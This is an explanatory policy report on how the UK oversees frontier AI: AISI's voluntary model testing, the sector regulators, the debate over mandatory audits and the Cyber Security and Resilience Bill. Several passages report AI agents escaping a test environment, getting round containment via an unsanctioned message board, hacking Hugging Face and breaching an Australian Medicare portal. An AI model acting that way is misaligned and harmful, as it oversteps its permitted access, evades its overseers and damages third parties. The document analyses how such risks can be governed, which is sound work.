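# Principles-based oversight and mandatory model audits for frontier AI in the United Kingdom

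## What is being compared, and who oversees frontier AI in Britain

The United Kingdom has no general law on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these models. British sector regulators, each with legal powers over one field such as finance or medicines, apply broad principles to the AI that firms use in that field. Separately, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the most capable models, often before their developers release them. Developers submit their models voluntarily, as AISI has no power to require them to.

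In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, argued in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The committee wants ministers to close ten gaps, including the lack of a legal power of access. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, disagreed on 6 December. He rejected a legal duty to have models independently tested before release and warned that a country that legislated alone might lose access to the newest models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. Officials also fear that a new regulator could lead AISI to lose its early access to American systems. Liam Byrne, the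 Labour MP who chairs the committee, maintains that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

Reynolds's answer is firmer than the government's record. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, and that year's King's Speech included a similar commitment. No such bill followed, as Rough (2026) records in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 did give ministers a power to make AI safety regulations, aimed chiefly at illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used it by mid-October. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has been less definite. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At Labour's party conference he said he would not "do a bill for the sake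 of doing a bill", as Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

Support for testing also does not settle the dispute, which is over whether testing should rest on custom or on law. Shortly before Reynolds spoke, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, called for testing before release to become the norm, but a norm can rest on either.

### Evaluation, audit, inspection and licensing

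Four words for scrutiny recur in this debate, and they describe different powers.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. It is like an optician's eye test, which measures how well someone sees but does not alone decide whether that person may drive. Most of AISI's work is evaluation. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a September briefing for Parliament, cites an AISI finding that the length of hacking and other cyber tasks the best models can reliably finish has doubled every five months since late 2024. This finding measures a trend but does not set the point at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

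A model audit is an independent examination of a model and its developer's safeguards against a stated standard, ending in a conclusion. It resembles a financial audit, in which an outside accountant examines a company's annual accounts and signs an opinion on them. The auditor may rely on evaluations as evidence, but will also want to know things that no test of the model can reveal, such as who inside the company can copy it or switch off its safeguards.

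Inspection depends on a right to enter and look. A council food officer can enter a restaurant kitchen without an appointment and check the fridge temperature. The equivalent for an AI developer would be an official with a right to see its records, its security arrangements and the models its staff use before public release.

Licensing makes an activity unlawful until an authority permits it, as with driving. A licensing authority usually requires an evaluation or an audit first, but Parliament could compel audits and still let developers release models without permission. The duty that Reynolds rejected, independent testing before release, is therefore less restrictive than a licence. The committee lists the power to halt a release as a separate gap from access, and that power goes further than an audit.

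### Standard, compulsion and overseer

A government can choose separately between principles and detailed rules, between goodwill and compulsion, and between sector regulators and a central authority, although it is easy to treat the three as a single choice between two camps.

One choice is whether to set the standard as a principle or a prescriptive rule. Principles-based regulation states a broad aim and leaves firms to decide how to meet it, while a prescriptive rule states in advance exactly what a firm must do. For frontier AI, a principle might require a developer to take reasonable steps to stop its model giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon. A prescriptive rule might name a test, set a maximum score, and forbid the release of any model that exceeds it.

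Another is whether the developer may refuse scrutiny. Compulsion can be partial, since a law might require a company to hand over a model for testing without requiring it to act on the results.

Either a separate regulator for each sector or a central body for all of them could oversee frontier AI. Britain currently has both. Sector regulation is compulsory, so a bank cannot opt out of the Financial Conduct Authority's principles, but cooperation with AISI, the central body, is voluntary.

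The table places AISI's testing beside five British regimes that have nothing particular to do with frontier AI.

| Regime | Principle or detailed rule | Voluntary or compulsory | Overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's testing of frontier models | Neither: AISI measures, and no law sets a pass mark | Voluntary | Central body |
| Consumer Duty for financial firms | Principle: act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers | Compulsory | Sector regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority |
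| Annual audit of larger companies' accounts | Principle: a "true and fair view", with detailed accounting standards beneath it | Compulsory | Private auditors, under a central body, the Financial Reporting Council |
| MOT test for older cars | Detailed rule | Compulsory | Approved garages, under a sector agency for vehicles |
| Safety marking of toys | Detailed technical standards, if the maker chooses to follow them in full | Safety law binds the maker, who may certify the toy without an outside check | Product safety authorities, mostly after sale |
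| Cyber Essentials, a security certificate for organisations | Detailed rule: five sets of technical controls | Voluntary, though some government contracts require it | Central scheme, which the National Cyber Security Centre backs |

Company audits show that a mandatory check can apply a broad principle. Large companies must be audited, and the Companies Act 2006 requires the auditor to judge whether the accounts give a true and fair view. Parliament could similarly require an independent opinion on whether an AI developer has kept severe risks acceptably low, while leaving the developer free to choose its safeguards. The comparison is not exact, because accountants can rely on detailed accounting standards, whereas Britain has not defined what level of risk from a frontier model is acceptable, which is another gap the committee identified. An auditor asked today whether a model was safe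 enough would have to set much of the standard themselves.

Toy safety rules, by contrast, are exact but can rely on the manufacturer's word. The technical standards even specify the size of a cylinder into which no loose part of a toddler's toy may fit. Yet a manufacturer that follows the relevant standards in full may test its own toy, sign a declaration and put the toy on sale without any outside body checking it first. An AI law could likewise list a dozen tests by name but let developers run them in private, so that the public would know only that the developer had reported a pass.

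### The people and bodies involved

AISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, after commitments by governments and companies at the Bletchley Park summit, and took its present name in 2025. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament in October, reports that AISI has more than 100 technical specialists. They test models before and after release and work with developers on safeguards. AISI is not a regulator and cannot fine companies or block releases.

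The sector regulators can do both within their fields. The Financial Conduct Authority supervises banks, insurers and investment firms. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency covers software that counts as a medical device. Ofcom covers broadcasting, telecoms and online safety, and a separate regulator enforces data protection law across the economy. The government asks them all to apply five common principles to AI. No single body co-ordinates them, which the Joint Committee on Human Rights criticises in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026).

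In central government, the Cabinet Office is responsible for AI strategy and for AISI. Narayan, the Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, attends Cabinet and holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department. The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which Lord Vallance chairs, leads the wider work on AI and reports directly to the Prime Minister.

Parliament's committees question ministers and companies and publish recommendations, which the government may reject. Byrne's committee, which covers business and science, opened a long-term inquiry in October. According to its notice *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), it first heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain why they had left over safety. The same day, it put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. AISI and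 senior officials gave evidence last. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, wants a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan in a September letter whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

The developers hold the models, the results of internal tests and the record of what went wrong, all of which everyone else needs to see. The four companies that appeared before Byrne's committee are all American or American-owned; Google DeepMind is based in London but is part of Google. Chinese companies also matter, because many of them publish open-weight models. Anyone can download the parameters of these models, so the developer cannot reliably withdraw a model after releasing it.

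### Where responsibility went in July 2026

Until the summer of 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was responsible for most of this. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July and abolished it within days. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported the break-up on 21 July, when it was still unclear where the Government Digital Service, which runs the state's online services, would go. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published the next day, set out a three-way split of the department.

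AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and AISI itself went to the Cabinet Office. Science and innovation went to the old business and trade department, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Online safety, telecoms and the Government Digital Service went to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) described responsibility for technology policy as scattered across government. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported that ministers admitted in September that parts of the old technology department had still not been assigned to a new one.

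The move put AISI closer to the Prime Minister but gave it no new legal powers. It also left people who would have to agree on any frontier AI law in different departments. Reynolds, who publicly argues against a testing duty, runs the business department, while the institute whose access he wants to protect belongs to the Cabinet Office. In October, Narayan assigned the plan for responding when AI agents cause serious harm jointly to the National Cyber Security Centre, the culture department and AISI.

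### One model, many sectors

Sector regulation works best when a product belongs to one sector. A heart monitor is always a medical device, so the medicines regulator can examine its maker. But a frontier model can be used in several sectors at once, for example to answer a bank's customers, draft letters for a clinic and write code for an electricity company. Each of these organisations is a deployer, meaning that it uses the model in a product or service. Each has its own regulator, but the developer that built the model may fall outside the remit of all these regulators.

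The difficulty becomes practical when a regulator wants evidence. The Financial Conduct Authority can ask the bank how it checked its chatbot and expect a decent answer on whether the chatbot misleads people about mortgages, because the bank can test that. But the bank probably does not know whether the underlying model can find unknown flaws in network software, has little reason to find out, and could not change the model if it did. Three regulators might put overlapping questions to three deployers and never reach the company that has the answer. Contracts can make this worse. The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often weaker and less able to spot or prevent harm.

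Some existing laws already apply to developers. Data protection law covers personal data used in training, and copyright law limits what developers may copy. Narayan has suggested that copyright makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that this overstates English law, because training on unlicensed work exposes a developer to a lawsuit from the owner, which is different from a ban. These laws deal with what goes into a model and do not require anyone to find out whether it can help an attacker break into a hospital's network.

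Sector regulators also usually take an interest only when a firm in their sector starts using a model, and the incidents that sharpened this debate happened earlier. During an internal evaluation in the summer of 2026, agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Narayan told Parliament that all the incidents reported that summer, including one of AISI's own, arose in testing or development, and that existing good practice would almost certainly have prevented them. He offered this as reassurance, and it may be reassuring about the likelihood of a repeat, but it is a problem for sector regulation because there was no deployer for any regulator to question.

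The sector regulators are still needed. According to Rough, some people hold that safety depends on the setting in which a system is used as well as on the model's capabilities, which is hard to dispute. An invented fact in a recipe might only spoil a dinner, but in medical advice it could injure a patient. A central tester cannot foresee every setting, and a medical regulator knows medical settings far better.

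The government has meanwhile begun to reach developers through the sectors they supply. On 19 October it tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as energy and health. Smith (2026), who opposes the clause, argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that if an energy company relied on a model, its developer could count as a critical supplier. Ministers could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and punish refusal. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a milder aim, to learn how AI-related cyber incidents occur and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation still to come. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the Bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications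 challenges* (2026). If Smith's reading is right, ministers were seeking a power to compel testing, at least where cyber security is at stake, only weeks before Reynolds argued against making testing a general duty.

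## The case for principles applied by existing regulators

The arrangement that Labour ministers now defend began under the Conservatives. On 29 March 2023, Rishi Sunak's government presented the White Paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* to Parliament. In it, ministers asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI in their own fields. The paper contained no plan for a general AI law or a single AI regulator.

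### Five principles without a new law

The principles are short, and each leaves a good deal to judgement:

- **Safety, security and robustness.** AI systems should work reliably, and the organisations responsible for them should keep identifying and managing the risks.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability.** People should know when an organisation is using AI on them, and should get an explanation that suits the stakes.
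- **Fairness.** AI should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair market outcomes.
- **Accountability and governance.** Someone identifiable should answer for the system.
- **Contestability and redress.** People should have a way to challenge a harmful decision or outcome.

Ministers also defined AI loosely because, as Macfarlanes' *What does a pro-innovation approach to AI mean for UK regulation?* notes, there was no consensus on a definition. They described AI as systems that can learn behaviour their makers did not spell out and can act without constant human direction.

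According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), the regulators that would have to consider the principles included the Information Commissioner's Office (which enforces data protection law), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Ofcom and the Health and Safety Executive.

The principles had no statutory force. Mishcon de Reya's *Government white paper proposes five principles for AI development and use* (2023) describes a plan for regulators to put them into practice through guidance. A regulator has only the powers that Parliament gives it, so the FCA can use the fairness principle when deciding how its own rules apply to a chatbot, but it cannot fine a bank for breaching the principle itself. Ministers proposed no legislation at the time, though they might later place regulators under a statutory duty to consider the principles, according to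 the law firm Wiggin. That duty would have applied only to regulators, not to the companies that build or use AI.

Central government was supposed to coordinate the system by monitoring how well the framework worked, assessing risks across the economy, looking out for new ones and helping companies whose products fell under several regulators. It also promised sandboxes, in which a firm tries out a product under a regulator's supervision.

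The government answered its consultation in February 2024 and kept its sector approach. It set aside £10 million to build regulators' expertise, planned a steering committee to coordinate them, and asked the main ones to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. It again put off the statutory duty. Ministers conceded that the most capable general-purpose models would probably need binding requirements eventually, but argued that it was too early to write them. The idea that frontier developers might need separate treatment therefore came from the government that designed the sector approach.

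More than a dozen regulators published plans that spring. The Information Commissioner's Office found that data protection law already contained close equivalents of many of the principles. The CMA was concerned about a few large technology companies' hold on the most capable models. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law, warned that its budget limited how much AI work it could take on. Even a regulator that knows how a principle applies in its field can lack the staff to check compliance.

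### What Labour kept and changed

Labour kept the five principles and the sector regulators when it took office in July 2024. Its manifesto had promised to add a binding law on the most powerful models, but it has not introduced one. Meanwhile, it pressed regulators to make AI easier to adopt. The investor Matt Clifford wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan for the government, and ministers adopted it in January 2025. The plan recommended that regulators report each year on how they had enabled innovation with AI.

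By the summer of 2026 the sector approach had its own legislative programme. The Business and Trade Committee's transcript of evidence from three ministers on 8 July, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), records several examples. Blair McDougall, a business minister, said that the Regulators (Growth Objective) Bill would give regulators new scope to run sandboxes. He expected many of these to involve AI, and mentioned clinical trials and self-steering ships, for which Britain has no regulatory framework. Kate Dearden, the employment rights minister, had opened a consultation that day on the technology employers use to monitor staff, with options from guidance to regulation. This followed the sector approach, since ministers had found a problem in the workplace and were considering a remedy only for the workplace.

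The government's language on frontier models hardened in the autumn. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported in early September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). He also told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". This was an appeal, because no British law lets a minister order a developer not to release a system.

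### A bank builds a customer adviser

Suppose a British bank licenses a frontier model from an American developer and uses it to build an adviser in its app. The bank connects the model to its product documents and each customer's account history. A customer with £40,000 in savings asks the adviser whether to move the money into an investment fund.

Data protection law is the first to apply to the bank, before any customer has asked a question. Using account histories in this way is likely to pose a high risk to people's privacy, so the bank must assess and reduce that risk in advance. The Information Commissioner can demand the assessment, carry out a compulsory audit of how the bank handles personal data, order it to stop using the data, and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commissioner can sometimes act against the developer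 too, for instance if it processes customers' messages on the bank's behalf and fails to keep them secure. But the audit covers only personal data, so a model that could plan an attack on a power station would pass if the developer had handled everyone's data lawfully.

If the adviser then recommends a particular fund to this customer in the light of their circumstances, the bank is giving investment advice, which it may do only with the FCA's permission. The advice must suit the customer. If it does not, the FCA can demand the bank's records, restrict its business, fine it and make it pay compensation. The bank is responsible even if the model made the mistake, just as it would be if a new employee had. This gives the bank a strong reason to test the adviser thoroughly and to demand information from the developer. Selling software to a bank does not normally require the FCA's permission,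 however, so the FCA has to reach the developer mainly through the bank, which can ask only for what its contract allows.

Now suppose that the developer also sells cloud computing, and will supply the model on reasonable terms only if the bank moves its other systems to that cloud. This is a matter for the CMA, which can fine the developer up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for abusing a dominant market position. The CMA can also set rules of conduct for companies that it designates as having lasting power in a digital market. It can use these powers directly against a developer, including a foreign one whose conduct affects trade in Britain. It can secure a fairer contract or an easier switch to a rival model, but it could not use competition law to make the developer test for dangerous capabilities.

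Finally, the developer's service fails on a Friday when many customers are due to be paid. Financial regulators require the bank to identify the services its customers depend on most and to recover them within a time limit the bank sets in advance. They could criticise a bank that had built an essential service on one model with no substitute. The Treasury can also designate an outside supplier as critical if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, and financial regulators can then make rules for the supplier itself. A single bank's adviser would hardly justify designation. The case would be much stronger if most large banks relied on the same model, although the rules would still cover only the services the developer sells to financial firms.

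All of these powers apply either to a product that someone is using or preparing to use, or to a company's conduct in a market. If the developer is testing a more capable successor that it has not yet offered to anyone, the Information Commissioner may have questions about the training data, but none of the four sets of powers would let a regulator find out what the new model can do.

### The argument for regulating use

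Supporters of the British approach would draw a different lesson from the bank. Laws that predate language models protected the customer's savings from the first day, so Parliament did not have to pass new ones. The most likely harm was bad advice, which a regulator already policed.

Their main argument is that the harm a model can do depends on how it is used. The White Paper argued that a chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop should not be regulated in the same way as a similar one used as part of a medical diagnosis. Likewise, the bank may use identical models to draft a marketing email and to recommend an investment. A rule about the model would be too strict for the email or too lax for the investment, while a rule about financial advice would apply only to the use that could lose customers their savings.

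The people who understand a use of AI should therefore judge it. The FCA knows how firms mis-sell investments because it has spent years punishing them. An AI regulator would have to recruit or borrow that expertise, and a bank might then receive conflicting instructions from two authorities about the same chatbot. However, expertise in a sector does not guarantee expertise in AI. At the July hearing, Justin Madders, a Labour MP, mentioned officials further down the chain who lacked the expertise to deal with AI and automation, and asked whether that required a new regulatory approach. McDougall agreed that it did.

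Supporters also argue that detailed rules date quickly. The 2023 White Paper warned that "rushed attempts to regulate AI too early would risk stifling innovation". AISI has since found that the length of cyber tasks the best models can finish was doubling every five months. If that rate held, the length grew roughly sixfold between November 2025, when ministers introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and December 2026, when the Bill was still before Parliament. A maximum test score written into the first draft would have been out of date before it became law. This is a good reason to keep test scores out of an Act of Parliament, but a much weaker reason to leave testing voluntary, because Parliament could require developers to submit their models and let a specialist body revise the tests every few months.

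Narayan gave MPs the fullest recent defence of leaving access voluntary. In July, Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat, asked him whether it was satisfactory that AISI could not compel companies to hand over their models. Narayan answered that legislation was secondary to the outcome. To his knowledge, no country outside the United States had used a statute to obtain models before release. He said Britain was the only country outside the United States that could test closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, although none of those companies was incorporated or trained its models in Britain. He attributed this to AISI's expertise, or "state capacity as the driver of the outcome rather than regulatory specification". He thought anyone who wanted to change the mechanism had to show that the change would not put the result at risk.

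He did not rule out a statutory footing at some point, and he called Britain's ability to examine the models "very tenuous". Both remarks weaken the case for leaving things as they are. A clumsy law might end such tenuous access, as Reynolds also fears, but so might a developer's change of mind. Three months later Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks working with developers and the American government to retain AISI's access. The effort succeeded, and AISI was by then testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This suggests that negotiation can work, but that the government has to keep negotiating.

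### Risks that begin with the developer

Critics reply that some of the worst risks have little to do with any particular use. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon, or can escape its developer's test environment, the danger exists before any bank or hospital uses it. Each sector regulator can reasonably regard such a risk as another body's responsibility. The White Paper judged it too soon to decide who in the chain from developer to deployer should be responsible for what. Deployers cannot settle this themselves, because they see only the finished product.

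One reply from defenders of the current approach is that nobody expects sector regulators to deal with these risks alone, because AISI exists for that purpose. Narayan told MPs that it studies cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons and loss of control, and that it passes what it learns both to developers, who can improve their safeguards, and to the security agencies, which can protect essential services. On this account Britain has sensibly divided the work between regulators, which have legal powers and oversee how AI is used, and a technical institute, which has no such powers and examines the models. The weakness is that the institute cannot compel a developer to act if the developer disputes a serious finding. When Maynard put it to Narayan that Britain could not stop the release of a dangerous model, Narayan replied, "We cannot stop those models," and added that Britain could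 not stop highly capable Chinese ones either.

That answer leads to the other reply, that Britain should put more effort into withstanding attacks than into controlling models. Narayan pointed out that British statutes do not apply to Chinese open-weight models. A hospital needs to survive an AI-assisted attack whichever model the attacker used. The government has done some of this work. In two pilot programmes, its cyber specialists used frontier AI to find and deal with 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of government code across 18 departments. Narayan announced in October that the programme would expand.

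The resilience argument is persuasive for open-weight models already in circulation, since no audit could recall them, but less so for the leading closed models, which are usually some months ahead. A few months' warning of what those models can do is most useful to the people who have to repair the hospital's systems. Resilience therefore makes early access to models more valuable, but it leaves open whether that access should depend on the developer's goodwill.

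### The October clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

In October 2026 the government moved towards a partial answer to the critics, working within the sector system. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates regulations from 2018 on the computer systems behind essential services and extends them to new kinds of organisation. These include data centres, companies that control large flows of electricity to smart appliances, and larger managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT. According to a Lords debate on 14 July, published by Westminster Brief, the last group is included because attackers got into Marks & Spencer by deceiving staff at one of its service providers. The Bill would require organisations to report a serious incident within 24 hours and in more detail within 72. Business Quarter notes that the Bill would cover some security breaches that have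 not yet disrupted a service.

It was unclear whether any of this applied to AI developers. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the Bill's definition of a relevant digital service, which covers search engines. Their explanatory note, published by the UK Parliament, describes the amendment as a probe, meant to make ministers explain whether the existing definition included language models and AI agents.

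On 12 October, Narayan said the government was considering how to strengthen the Bill's regime so that the risks of AI-enabled attacks and loss of control "are better understood and protected against". The Cabinet Office describes loss of control as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. Narayan's examples were finding and reporting near misses, reducing AI-related risk across organisations, and investigating incidents so that others could learn from them. A week later the government tabled its new clause.

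The clause would most likely affect a frontier developer through its customers. As introduced in 2025, the Bill already allowed regulators to designate a company as a critical supplier if an incident in its systems could disrupt an essential service and seriously affect the economy or daily life. Smith's warning that developers could count as critical suppliers rests on this category. Smith believes it might even include the developer of an open-weight model, who may have no contract with an energy company that uses the model and may not know that the company uses it. The bank's adviser would probably not trigger the clause by itself, because the 2018 regulations leave banks to the financial regulators, but a power company might well use the same model.

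The powers of inspection and compulsory testing that Smith describes would go well beyond anything AISI has. But they could not take effect until ministers made the secondary legislation that Telecompaper reported, which is detailed regulations under an Act. Those regulations would have to settle most of what a developer would want to know, such as how heavily an essential service must rely on a model before its developer is covered, what counts as a near miss, and whether an inspector may examine a model still in development.

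The stated aim, to learn from AI-related cyber incidents, is narrow. A model's ability to help with a biological weapon, or to defraud pensioners by telephone, would be relevant only if it also threatened the systems that the Bill protects. Even the incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face might not be covered. It was the kind of loss of control that ministers had in mind, but it began inside a developer and had no obvious victim among British essential services. An inspector might be able to ask about it if the regulations covered OpenAI as a supplier to the energy industry, but probably not if they covered only the systems that OpenAI runs for energy companies.

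Smith also complained about the timing, since the government introduced the clause at the last stage at which peers could make substantial changes and left them about a week to study it. The Lords' National Resilience Committee made the opposite criticism of the Bill, concluding in November that it fell short of the security standards the country needed (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). The committee urged ministers to widen the scope of cyber regulation and give regulators enough resources to enforce it. Burnham's break-up of the technology department also led Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, to question whether the team responsible for the Bill would stay in place.

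The Lords were due to take the Bill up again on 7 December. Once it becomes law, ministers will still have to consult on the AI regulations and write them before any inspector can visit a developer.

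## The case for mandatory audits

The October clause would reach an AI developer only through the essential services that rely on its models. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asks for obligations that apply directly to frontier developers. This is the fullest British proposal for compulsory scrutiny of these models. The committee has seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, so most of the members pressing ministers to legislate belong to the ministers' own party.

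The committee presents safety as a condition of growth. It cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to UK labour productivity growth over the next decade, and argues that Britain will get the full benefit only if people and businesses trust the technology. This claim is hard to test, and millions of people started using chatbots without waiting for regulation. Hospitals and banks are more cautious, though, and could use an independent auditor's opinion when choosing a model. The committee also believes that Britain could export AI assurance, which means checking other people's AI systems.

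### The ten gaps

The first item on the committee's list is the lack of a definition of acceptable risk. Auditors have no standard to apply without one. A risk threshold might, for example, require extra safeguards once a model could guide someone with an ordinary biology degree through steps in making a pathogen that they could not manage with a search engine. The committee wants the government to decide which risks society should accept, taking advice from scientists and answering to Parliament.

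Two more gaps concern access to models and independent verification of what developers claim about them. Anthropic's release of a model in September 2026 without AISI testing showed that voluntary access can fail. Even with a month's access, AISI could still have to take the developer's word that the version it tested is the one customers will get. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne told the Prime Minister at a hearing on 30 November that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A developer may have good reasons to redact, such as an unfixed security flaw, but at present it judges those reasons itself. A statutory auditor could read the full text and tell the public whether the missing parts changed the conclusion.

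The committee also wants controls before release that cover training, a company's internal use of its own models, and containment, which means keeping an AI system inside the computers set aside for it. In a September letter to Narayan, published by the House of Commons, Dame Chi Onwurah wrote that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had got round the limits on their test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. An audit just before release would have come too late. Internal use is also becoming more important. AISI wrote to Burnham in late November that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. A new model may therefore do months of consequential work before any customer sees it.

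The committee wants evidence of safety before a model is released. This would reverse the burden of proof, because today a government worried about a model has to find the danger itself and then persuade the developer to act. The committee asks for even stronger safeguards when a release is irreversible, as with an open-weight model.

Incident reporting is a separate gap because some failures appear only after the audit. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal for Australian Medicare data, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Britain would have had no stronger right to a prompt warning, and the 24-hour reporting deadline in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill may not apply to frontier developers.

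The power to stop would let the state restrict or halt a model's deployment. In 2026, peers also called for emergency shutdown powers for systems already in operation. A halt before release costs the developer money and delays its customers, but an emergency shutdown might cut off a hospital in the middle of a shift. An official would need much stronger evidence to justify a shutdown and would probably have much less time to gather it.

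The last two gaps are liability and protection for whistleblowers, both of which would help to catch problems that an audit misses. If a developer had to compensate the people its model injured, it would have a reason to look for faults that the auditor had not thought of. Employees see the work every day, so they can notice problems that an occasional audit does not. British employment law already protects workers who report a danger to health or safety, but the protection is strongest when they go to their employer or to a body on an official list, and Britain has no frontier AI regulator to put on that list. Even if it did, an engineer in San Francisco would usually need the protection of American law.

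### A regulator separate from AISI

The proposed regulator would be separate from AISI, partly because AISI depends on developers being candid with it. Their engineers will probably describe a weakness more freely to a research partner than to an official who can fine their employer. AISI also helps developers improve their safeguards, so if it became the regulator it would sometimes have to judge its own advice.

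Separation would create a second body competing for the few people who can do this work. The committee itself warns that AI safety is impossible to manage unless the government can assemble the right skills. A sensible compromise would be for the regulator to hold the legal powers and commission AISI to run the tests. Developers would then know that anything AISI found could reach the regulator, so the arrangement would lose some of the candour that separation was meant to protect.

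In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, given at Imperial College London, Narayan (2026) offered a historical precedent for building expertise first. He recalled that early laws to protect children in mills achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He concluded that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws. The example supports his critics' case at least as well, because the 1833 Act gave the inspectors a right to enter the mills. AISI has no such right, although it has far more experts than the inspectorate had.

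Any regulator would also have to decide when an old assessment no longer counted. After release, a developer can train a model further, connect it to a web browser, let it work unsupervised for longer, or relax a safeguard, so an audit completed in March may be a poor guide to the system on sale in September. Reasonable triggers for a fresh assessment would include a marked rise in capability, a new kind of access to the outside world, and a serious incident. If the triggers were too sensitive, auditors would spend their time on minor updates, but if they were too loose, a developer could reach a dangerous capability through a series of small changes, none of which required a new audit. The regulator could prevent this by measuring change since the last audit rather than since the last update.

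The committee sets out five approaches that may all be necessary alongside audits: targeted legislation for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention.

### Developers set the thresholds and mark the results

The best argument for making audits mandatory is that the leading developers decide for themselves whether their safeguards are good enough. Under the safety frameworks they publish, each company names the capabilities that would worry it, chooses the tests and judges the results. It can also change the framework. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is understandable, since the company may fear losing customers to a less careful competitor,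 but a rival's release does not make people any safer from a dangerous model.

Some invented numbers show how a well-run company might take too much risk without anyone being reckless or dishonest. Suppose that a release would earn the developer £2 billion and be worth another £3 billion to its customers, but carries a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing £10 trillion. The expected cost of the disaster is £10 billion, twice the total benefit, so the release would be bad for society. Now suppose that the whole company is worth £500 billion. It cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only £0.5 billion, well below the £2 billion it would earn. Greater liability would not fully correct this, because a company cannot pay more compensation than it can cover with what it owns.

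Developers can reasonably object that they know their models better than any outside auditor does, and that a public disaster would ruin their reputations. Auditors can also have the wrong incentives, particularly if the developer chooses and pays them. Parliament could address this by having the regulator appoint auditors and pay them from a levy on developers, although the regulator would then answer to ministers who want AI companies to invest in Britain.

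A harder problem is that nobody can measure a one in 1,000 chance of disaster. Evaluations have limits, so an auditor would also have to rely on judgement, and might judge less well than the developer's own staff. The argument still supports giving the final decision to someone who does not profit from the release and has to explain the decision to the people who would suffer if it were wrong, even though it does not prove that audits would be more accurate.

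### Other proposals since 2023

Parliament's committees reached parts of this position earlier. *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), a report by the House of Lords communications committee, called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models. *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, a summary by the technology trade body techUK, records that peers also wanted accredited standards, common auditing methods, and powers for some regulators to investigate and punish.

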